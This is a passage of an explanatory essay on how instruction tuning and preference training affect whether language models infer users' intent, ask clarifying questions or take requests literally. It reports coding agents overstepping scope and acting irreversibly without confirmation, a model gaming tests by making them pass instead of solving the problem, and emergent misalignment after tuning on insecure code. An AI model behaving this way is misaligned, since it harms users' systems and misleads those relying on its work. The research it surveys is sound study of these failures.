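Base models can often work out what a remark implies, but they don't reliably respond as someone who wants to help would. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a reasonable guess about web text, where requests often come in lists.

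About a thousand requests with good responses may be enough to instruction-tune a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. The pretrained model can probably already continue the text as a helpful person would, and tuning makes it do so by default, since so few examples could hardly teach it how to answer every kind of request.

### How a few examples can change most replies

During instruction tuning, the model still learns by predicting tokens, but only the response counts toward its loss, which is −log P(response | request). To see what an update does, we can reuse the sum over hidden variables from the argument about prediction. The hidden variable is now who writes the text after the request. For simplicity, it has only two values, a helpful respondent and anyone else:

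P(response | request) = w × P(response | helpful, request) + (1 − w) × P(response | other, request)

The weight w is the probability that a helpful respondent comes next. Suppose it is only 0.05 in the base model. Suppose also that a helpful respondent would begin the recipe with the word "Tiramisu" 20 percent of the time, and any other writer 0.2 percent of the time. The model then gives that opening a probability of

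0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.002 ≈ 0.012

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a helpful respondent is writing rises from 0.05 to 0.84 given this opening. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds of w is r − w, where r is the new probability. Here the gradient is 0.79, so training increases w. An example about a resignation letter also increases w, although it has nothing to do with desserts. Once enough examples have raised w to 0.9, the opening has a probability of about 0.18, which is 15 times as high as before, even though training has added no information about tiramisu.

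The argument requires only that a real network use some of the same components to anticipate a helpful reply on any topic, even though it does not store w as a single number. Research on the characters that models can imitate gives this some support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes the persona selection model, a proposal by Marks and colleagues that models learn to simulate many people and fictional characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the paper's own experiments, after models were trained on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits appeared in the Assistant's replies. The stories gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, so the models probably represent the Assistant and human characters in overlapping ways.

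*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related view in which post-training forms the assistant from fragments of many speakers. On either view, how well a tuned model can infer what its users mean would depend partly on how well the helpful people in its pretraining text understand each other.

Raising w cannot supply a skill that the model lacks. If the model makes mistakes in long sums even when it writes as a helpful respondent, a larger w only makes it attempt more sums. To get them right, it needs a new or better computation, which it can't learn from examples about recipes and resignation letters. The same is true of intent. Once tuning has made helpfulness the default, a model that already recognizes "This soup needs salt" as a request may begin to act on it. A model that takes the remark as a comment on the cooking will reply helpfully, but still as if it were only a comment.

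### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 example requests and responses, without reinforcement learning or preference data. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote most of the others themselves, keeping the responses uniform in style and the requests varied.

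Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as that of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 65 percent. These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 still won most comparisons. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues had tuned on 52,000 examples. These were models from early 2023, but the result showed that a strong base model could compete with them after tuning on a small set of examples.

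Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed how to handle harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it was more likely to give an unsafe reply when the user's malicious intent was implicit. It may have failed to infer the intent, or inferred it and answered anyway because so few examples had taught it little about when to refuse.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B with its tuned chat version token by token. They had the chat model reply to 1,000 requests. At each position in a reply, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and checked which tokens it ranked highest for the next token. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7 percent of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2 percent of the time.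 Most of the tokens on which the models differed related to style or safety, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot".

This overstates how similar the two models are. At every position, the base model continues a reply that the tuned model has begun, so it doesn't have to interpret the request itself. The models differed most in the first few tokens, which often determine which reading of the request the reply follows. A few different tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95 percent of moves. Working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very hard.

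Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behavior without any tuning. Their prompt, URIAL, included three sample exchanges. Yu and colleagues later used the same template for AltPrag. OpenAI models graded replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the developer's instruction-tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, up from 2.90 with a bare template but still below the tuned version's 4.47. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the base models must already have had whatever ability they showed, apart from what they could pick up from three examples.

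### Learning to follow requests without seeing any

Hewitt and colleagues went further by tuning base models on LIMA's responses with every request replaced by an empty string. From this data, a model can learn what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request. They also tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title.

An automatic judge compared each model's replies with those of the same base model after ordinary tuning on LIMA. A model as good as the ordinarily tuned one would win 50 percent of the time.

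| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B, wins (%) | OLMo 7B, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuned on responses without requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Tuned on math word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4 | – |

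Models tuned on responses alone came close to the performance of models tuned on both requests and responses. Some responses begin by restating the request, which might have taught the models how the two are connected, but the result for OLMo hardly changed when Hewitt and colleagues removed these restatements. Models tuned on poems or math problems still gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Only the chess data was too narrow for this, and models tuned on it answered almost everything with a list of moves.

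The rules in the last row involve no learning. One gradually raises the probability of ending the reply, another discourages repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Much of the visible difference between a base model and an assistant therefore comes from simple behaviors, such as ending a reply at the right point.

The OLMo results are especially useful because OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining text. Many later base models were trained on such data, as the previous section described, so a similar result from them would be less surprising.

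To explain the results, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models already connect requests with responses. They checked whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to a different request. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so 80.4 percent of the time and the tuned version 77.4 percent, so tuning had not improved the connection.

A model can pass this test with little grasp of intent, because matching topics is usually enough. If the request mentions tiramisu, for example, the model only has to choose a tiramisu recipe over a resignation letter. A harder version would pair one request with two responses on the same topic, only one of which does what the user wanted. If the user says "It's cold in here", the two responses might be an offer to close the window and a remark about the weather.

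### Task complexity

Researchers disputed the hypothesis partly because it never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. For a task T and a target score δ, such as 90 percent correct, they define

C(T, δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

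C(T, δ | model) = the length of the shortest such program that can also use the model's weights

A program that solves grade-school math problems without a model must contain everything it needs to understand English and do arithmetic. A program that can use a model's weights only has to contain whatever gets the model to solve the problems. The difference in length between the two programs is the information that the model holds about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many complex tasks once it can use a pretrained model.

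This lets us compare the earlier evidence by program length. URIAL is a program that is mostly a prompt, and LIMA's method is a program containing 1,000 examples and the code to train on them. A program can also contain a small set of changes to the model's weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried all three kinds and recorded the best score at each length. The length includes the script and any data it needs, compressed using the model itself, but not standard Python libraries.

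Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every measurement is an upper limit, and a shorter program might exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also could not estimate the length without a model, so they could not calculate how much information a model holds. Instead, they used networks with random weights as a baseline.

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent, and most of those bytes were the Python script. A program of similar length improved Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Instruction following took larger programs, with the models scoring best at slightly more than 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny compared with terabytes of pretraining text.

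With a randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B, the best score any program reached was 1.1 percent on math and 26.6 percent on instruction following. With the pretrained model, the best scores rose to 67.6 and 68.5 percent, but reaching them took programs of about 0.6 and 3 megabytes. With the post-trained model, making the program larger than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference. Post-training also raised the scores. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best math score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent.

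Pretraining thus made good performance possible, and later training made it easier to reach. It is less clear how much later training helped by bringing out existing abilities, because both models were trained on data for the math and instruction tasks during post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also took their pretrained models from the end of the main pretraining stage, so the comparison includes any effects of mid-training.

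The tests covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not intent inference. The instruction test checks rules that a program can verify, such as "use only lowercase". A model can pass by doing exactly what the words say, which is nearly the opposite of working out an implicature. The yes-or-no test of indirect answers would be easy to add. The five solved examples that helped GPT-3 on that test amount to a short program, but nobody has measured how the score grows with program length or compared this relationship across training stages.

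### Gains that go beyond style

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that tuning does more than the hypothesis allows. They tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. On math and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

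They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the math version solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their replies, it preferred the LIMA version's in 84.4 percent of cases and the math version's in 0.24 percent.

This weakens much of the early support for the hypothesis, because Lin et al. and Hewitt et al. relied on automatic judges. If a judge gives higher scores to chatty, well-organized answers, models will seem to learn mostly style from tuning. The same bias may also affect GPT-4.1's grades on AltPrag.

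Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition includes the target score. A few hundred bytes can get a model most of the way to that score, but the last few points may require far more information. This reconciles most of the measurements. It also makes the hypothesis a matter of degree, because there is no principled cutoff for how short a program must be, or how high a score it must reach, for an adaptation to count as superficial.

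Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, call a change superficial if the model can make it in its output layer, which turns internal activations into token probabilities. They trained only this layer of base Llama 2 models to imitate the chat versions. This removed all the unsafe and toxic replies on their tests, as full tuning had. It also recovered 78 percent of full tuning's improvement in truthful answers, but only 58 percent of its improvement in math.

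In one of their examples, Toula buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The base model adds up the three prices and ignores how many dozen she bought. With the new output layer, it works through the problem in steps and gets $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. Laying out the steps was enough to make it account for the quantities, but not to make it add correctly. The fully tuned model writes much the same solution with the right total, $694.

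Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves how a model reasons and combines information from its context. Inferring intent also depends on context, so tuning might improve it too, but they did not test this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that they see no reason to limit "superficial" to the output layer. In their tests, training only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, while some programs that were short did much better on math. If training only the output layer fails, that shows the change lies deeper in the network, but the change could still be small.

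### Old abilities under a thin change

If tuning mostly selects among abilities, the abilities it does not select should remain afterward. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this in models small enough to examine internally. In the main experiment, they first trained a model to count how often a chosen letter occurs in a string, with far more practice on *a* than on *b*. They then tuned it to count only *b*. In some of the tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

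The model learned this shortcut, so it answered correctly on the tuning data but incorrectly once the two counts were no longer correlated. After tuning, it seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but much of the ability came back when Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 neurons. Linear probes could also still recover the number of *a*'s from the activations. Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin, local change a wrapper.

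Jain and colleagues repeated part of the study with models that write simple children's stories. The models had learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and the researchers tuned them to stop. The most effective method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same as for a control model that had never seen stories with twists. The researchers then trained the tuned models and the control to write twists. After 30 updates, the share was 44 or 56 percent for the tuned models, depending on the learning rate in the first round of tuning, and 31 percent for the control. After 300 updates, it was 81 or 69 percent for the tuned models and 44 percent for the control. The tuned models had evidently kept something that the control lacked. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably small.

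Fine-tuning sometimes damaged the old ability, especially when Jain and colleagues used a higher learning rate and the old ability was only loosely related to the new task. The models were far smaller than any chatbot, but the experiments still show that a tuned model's failure to do something is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. An assistant that takes a hint literally may still have the base model's ability to understand it, masked by a habit of responding to the literal words. A later section covers attempts to decode such abilities from a model's activations.

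### What a model learns from a response depends on the reason for it

In the tiramisu example, the model moved toward the kind of writer who would have produced the response. The same response can suggest different kinds of writer, depending on what the user asked for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested this with three sets of coding examples. In the first, the assistant writes code with security flaws the user did not ask for, without warning them. In the second, it answers the same requests with secure code. In the third, it writes the same insecure code as in the first, but the user has asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course.

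*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models tuned on the unrequested insecure code began to misbehave on subjects far from programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models tuned on secure code or on insecure code that the user had asked for. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material explains the flaws without any malice on the assistant's part.

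The two-writer equation gives the same prediction. Let w now be the weight on a respondent who means harm, and suppose it starts at 0.001. If the user wants working code, a harmful respondent might insert a flaw half the time, and a well-meaning one only 1 percent of the time, by mistake. Seeing a flaw then raises the probability that the respondent is harmful from w = 0.001 to r ≈ 0.048, so training increases w. If the user has asked for flawed code, both respondents would supply it. The flaw is then no evidence of harm, so r equals w and training no longer increases w.

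In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that a single sentence can have a similar effect. During tuning on insecure code, they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. When they tested the model without that sentence, it misbehaved much less than a model whose tuning examples had lacked the sentence. A longer description of an assistant whose code often contains subtle errors also reduced misbehavior, but a very similar text that left out the errors did not, so the effect depended on the prompt's content.

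Tan and colleagues propose that without the prompt, the model perceives malign intent in the examples, and that the prompt provides another explanation for them. Their more mechanical account is that the prompt makes the behavior less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. The two accounts are nearly equivalent in the equation, because if the prompt already sets w close to 1, training can increase it only slightly.

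Tan and colleagues also tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and some broad misbehavior followed. Those answers harm no one, so malice doesn't seem to explain all of the misbehavior. The model may associate odd tastes with other ways of being unlike a normal assistant.

Dubiński and colleagues reran the classroom comparison and found that the harmless framing had not completely removed the misbehavior. GPT-4.1, tuned on the insecure code that users had asked for, gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when the questions were worded like the classroom requests, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, while models tuned on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed the effect in only 0.3 percent of answers. Betley is an author of both papers, so the rerun is not fully independent.

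The model misbehaved in response to a statement that the answer would not intentionally contain errors and was for legitimate purposes only. A reader who understood the user's intention would have no reason to answer badly. The model seems to have partly learned to associate the classroom wording with bad answers, regardless of what the wording meant. Models tuned with other explanatory prompts also misbehaved after some prompts with the opposite meaning. So what a model learns from tuning can depend on the apparent reason for a response, but the model can still react to surface features of the request.

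Several experiments have reproduced the basic effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after tuning on bad advice in several fields, but not after tuning on good advice in the same fields. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists further reproductions, including some with reasoning models. To explain why the change spreads so widely, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that different kinds of bad data lead models toward a shared internal representation of misalignment. This general solution reaches a lower loss and is more stable than one limited to the training task.

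Some researchers object that real tuning data are never this one-sided, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful replies. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as Python text. The helpful examples set the model's default behavior, but the insecure code still affected its replies to prompts that resembled that code.

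None of these experiments tuned a model on replies that merely miss the user's point. If such replies have the same kind of effect, a model tuned on many literal answers to indirect requests would learn to answer like a literal-minded person, perhaps even on subjects outside the examples. The effect should be much weaker if the users in the examples wanted literal answers.

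## Do the training signals reward guessing, asking or taking requests literally?

Fine-tuning moves a model toward the kind of writer who would have produced the responses it learns from, so how it handles vague requests depends largely on how those responses handle them. Suppose a user gives a model a 3,000-word report and writes, "Make the report shorter," without mentioning that it's for a director who will spend two minutes on it. The model could guess what the user needs and write a one-page summary, take the request literally and trim a few hundred words, or ask who will read the report and how long it should be.

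### One vague request under three signals

Suppose 100 people each write a demonstration response to this request for instruction tuning. Sixty write a summary, 25 trim the text and 15 ask a question. The model with the lowest loss would give these three kinds of reply probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Demonstrations therefore pass on whatever habits the writers have. But writers who cannot reach the user have a good reason to guess, because their questions will never be answered.

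In RLHF, the model that predicts raters' judgments, known as the reward model, gives each reply a score r:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If raters prefer the summary to the question 70 percent of the time, the summary's score should be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reinforcement learning that follows includes a penalty of weight β for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. In the simplest version, the best solution is

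P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β)

Suppose the model was equally likely to summarize or to ask before this stage. With β = 0.5, it will now ask about 16 percent of the time, and with β = 0.2, only 1.4 percent. A weak penalty can therefore make the model summarize almost every time, even though raters preferred the question in 30 percent of comparisons. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

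A third signal comes from a program that checks stated requirements. The only requirement here is that the report get shorter, so the program might check whether the file has fewer words than before. A good summary passes, but so does a version without the conclusions. Asking a question fails because it leaves the file unchanged. The check therefore discourages the model from asking the user what she needs, and doesn't reward it for working that out. A developer could add a test that the conclusions are still there, but then the developer has inferred what the user needs in advance.

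### Why a rater may prefer a confident guess

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked replies. OpenAI told them to infer as best they could what the writer of each prompt wanted, to consider implicit intentions such as wanting a truthful answer, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

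The last instruction probably removed many of the prompts that were best answered with a question. The contractors also knew no more about the user than the model did. Their reading of the prompt stood in for the user's intent, so the model learned to choose the reading a contractor would find likely. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, but some of their disagreements may have been about the quality of a reply rather than what the user wanted.

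For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for training the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote one reply to a prompt, received a score and was then given an unrelated prompt, so nothing a user might have said next could affect the score.

This matters because a question pays off only in the next turn. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right, L the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of answering a question. On average, asking is better for the user when

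(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose p is 0.6 for the report. If the user needs five minutes to read an unsuitable version and explain what is wrong with it, guessing will take up two minutes of her time on average. Answering a question might take her 30 seconds, so she is better off if the model asks.

A rater who sees only one turn doesn't have to answer a clarifying question or correct a wrong guess. The rater compares a finished report with a one-line question, and a rater who would have made the same guess sees nothing wrong with the report. A careful rater could imagine the rest of the conversation, but the comparison doesn't require it.

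The raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the instruction-tuned baseline 73 percent of the time, while versions of GPT-3 tuned on two public collections of language tasks won less than 30 percent of the time against the same baseline. But this evaluation, like the training, compares single replies, so it would not reveal that a model asks too few questions.

### Preference training and grounding acts

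In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models use three grounding acts, which are moves that check or build shared understanding: asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what the other person said. In one example, a student learning English says that they lead their class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" In the teacher's place, GPT-3.5 wrote that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility.

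They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. They gave the model the real conversation before each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in the human and the model messages. Averaged over the three acts, GPT-3.5 used them 77.5 percent less often than people did. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9 percent of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8 percent of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in those conversations, though the human supporters seldom did either (3.1 percent of messages).

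A model could also ask many questions but at the wrong moments, so Shaikh and colleagues measured whether the model and the human expert used the same act at the same point, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgments and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. People who took the model's place in the support conversations averaged about 0.38, so even people often disagree with the expert about when to ask.

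To find out which stage of training was responsible, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three passes on instruction-tuning conversations, then three passes on preference data with DPO, saving ten checkpoints in each stage. Agreement with people didn't change with more instruction tuning, but it fell as DPO continued, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifications.

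Agreement can fall even when some grounding acts become more common. After DPO, follow-ups fell from 20.0 to 16.0 percent of messages, but acknowledgments rose from 12.1 to 19.1 percent, well above the human rate of 12.9 percent, and clarifications rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. DPO seems to have made the model worse at choosing when to acknowledge someone, even though it did so more often.

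Each correlation also rests on ten checkpoints from a single run. DPO started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint with the highest agreement, and that score was probably due partly to luck, so the drop between the two stages may look larger than it was. But this selection effect wouldn't explain a steady decline within the DPO stage. Shaikh and colleagues also saw agreement fall by about 40 percent in 7-billion-parameter Llama models that other researchers had tuned on human feedback, with either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train InstructGPT.

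One possible reason is that, in the preference data used for DPO, 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. The argument about single turns predicts this difference, but the preferences are synthetic, so they do not show what human raters would have chosen. The percentages also cover all questions, not just those that check what the user meant.

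Telling GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts made it use them too often. Its share of follow-ups rose to 42.3 percent, one and a half times the human supporters' share. Shaikh and colleagues consider the improvement in agreement minimal. Agreement did not improve for clarifications, but for follow-ups it rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 for people. The model may have had some ability to identify when a follow-up was appropriate that it did not use by default.

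### What developers want now

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. For example, a user who pastes in only an error message probably wants an explanation. If the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should also assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and not ask trivial questions.

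For the report, the model could write the one-page summary, mention that it assumed a busy reader and offer a longer version. The user gets a draft at once and can see what the model guessed. A rater who sees only one turn could reward this reply too, so preference training doesn't have to discourage every way of checking what the user meant.

OpenAI wants more caution when a model can act on the world. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional emails from the past six months. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Here the model departs from the literal request to protect the user from a mistake.

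A model may also infer a goal that it doesn't have permission to pursue. If a user describes a conflict with a colleague, OpenAI wants the model to offer advice but never to message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so these rules are evidence of the company's aims rather than its models' behavior.

Anthropic puts more of the burden on the person writing the request. *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers who use Claude models, advises them to ask explicitly for anything beyond what the task strictly requires. If a developer writes "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude may only suggest changes, even if the developer wanted it to make them. Unlike "Can you pass the salt?", this question has a sensible answer when read more literally, so the wording alone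 doesn't show that the developer wanted more.

Anthropic also provides two sample instructions for Claude with opposite effects. One is to infer the most useful likely action and carry it out when the user's intent is unclear. The other is to give information and recommendations instead, and to change files only when explicitly asked. The right response to the same ambiguous sentence can therefore depend on the product.

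Some newer Claude models follow instructions more literally than older ones. In a 2025 guide, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models, and that customers who liked the earlier models' "above and beyond" behavior might now have to request it. In its guide to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that the model interprets prompts "literally and explicitly", especially at lower effort settings. Anthropic also lists literal instruction following among the differences between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6.

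At least in the Claude 4 models, a more literal response can result from deliberate training rather than a failure to understand. The link with effort also suggests that Opus 4.8 can interpret a request more broadly when it does more work, though these Anthropic guides include no test of this.

A model can, however, both take requests literally and do more than they ask. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files and add flexibility that nobody requested. It also says that Claude sometimes concentrates on making tests pass instead of solving the general problem. One would expect this behavior from rewarding automatic checks, but Anthropic's guide doesn't give the cause.

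### When the speaker turns out to be literal

The March 2026 study *When Contextual Inference Fails* uses a building game to test whether models adjust to the speaker. A speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for a stack of two beside it, without giving a color for the second. The context suggests that the second stack should be blue too. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only when the context supplies the right one. The builder can rely only on what the other speaker, Literal Lisa, actually says, since the contextual guess is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives 8 complete instructions, and the builder sees the intended structure after every attempt.

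In one version of the game, the builders rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.28 points and Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.1. People showed the largest gap. On complete instructions, the models were equally confident with both speakers, so they had learned that inferences about Lisa tended to fail, not just that she was a difficult partner. When Pia took over from Lisa, GPT-5.1's confidence recovered, as people's did, while Gemini's stayed low.

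As reported earlier, GPT-5.1 and Gemini also chose the contextual reading less often with Lisa, but Claude did not. Giving up the contextual reading doesn't reveal what Lisa wants, since her words fit several structures, so the sensible response is to ask her.

In a second version, the models could ask questions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If a guess is right with probability p, it earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. Asking therefore scores higher on average when p is below 0.75. A builder who knew the speakers would question Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none.

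The table shows the average number of questions for each speaker's 20 instructions. The last column estimates the total score from these averages.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures (%) | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1 | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4 | 225 |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 had become less confident in its guesses about Lisa in the rating version, yet it never asked her a question here. Gemini asked about almost every incomplete instruction, including all those from Pia that it could safely have completed, and the penalties for its questions put it behind GPT-5.1. It also built about one structure in seven wrongly, so missing details were not its only problem.

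The ideal builder would score 340, and one that never asked and always followed the context would score 240 if it made no other mistakes. By this estimate, all three models would have scored higher by following that rule.

People asked more selectively, although their task was different. Asking carried no penalty, but they never received an answer. Half never asked a question. The other 40 asked Lisa questions on 37.1 percent of trials and Pia on 27.5 percent.

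The results also suggest that not every later model asks as few questions as the 2023 models did. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. However, these models had been told they could ask, while nobody had told the models in the support conversations to do so. The models in the game lacked a way to decide which speaker to ask.

### Coding agents that guess

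A wrong guess about colored blocks loses a few points, but a coding agent that guesses wrong can delete files or change live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It has 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task comes in 32 wordings. Some leave the intended action vague, and others refer to the target only as something like "the old one" when several objects would fit. The wordings also vary in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or live systems. The correct action and the test environment are the same for all 32 wordings of a task.

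A program compares the system before and after each run. It counts a run as overstepping if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The table gives percentages of all runs. In the remaining runs, the agent mostly refused, stopped after planning or ended without a useful reply.

| Agent software and model | Correct action only | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
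| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

When the agents acted, they overstepped in 56 to 68 percent of runs. Vagueness about the target did the most harm. The agents acted in 70.9 percent of runs when the target was described exactly and still acted in 59.5 percent when the description was vaguest, but the share of those actions that were fully correct fell from 67.9 to 8.6 percent. The low figure reflects how often agents acted without enough information to know what the user meant, rather than poor inference, because the vaguest wordings do not identify the target.

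Agents exceeded the scope of the task in 31.4 percent of their actions even when the instructions named the target exactly, so vagueness does not fully explain the problem. Some of those instructions were vague about the action, but agents also used broader commands than they needed.

The possible damage had almost no effect on whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it could spread and be impossible to undo. OpenAI's rule about irreversible actions calls for a much larger difference. The agents asked more questions when the target was vague, probably because a vague target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete. Danger alone doesn't suggest a question, even when it is a good reason to ask for confirmation.

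Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completing tasks selects for this bias toward action. The example of the shortened file shows how that could happen, but they did not train any models, so their benchmark cannot confirm it. In OpenCode, the share of runs in which the model asked a question ranged from 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-v4 to 38.3 percent for Haiku 4.5, which suggests that the models differ, and perhaps their training does too. The software also matters, since Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

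No one confirmed the agents' commands, which may have encouraged them to go ahead. Two of the three models were small versions, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

### Which mistake costs more?

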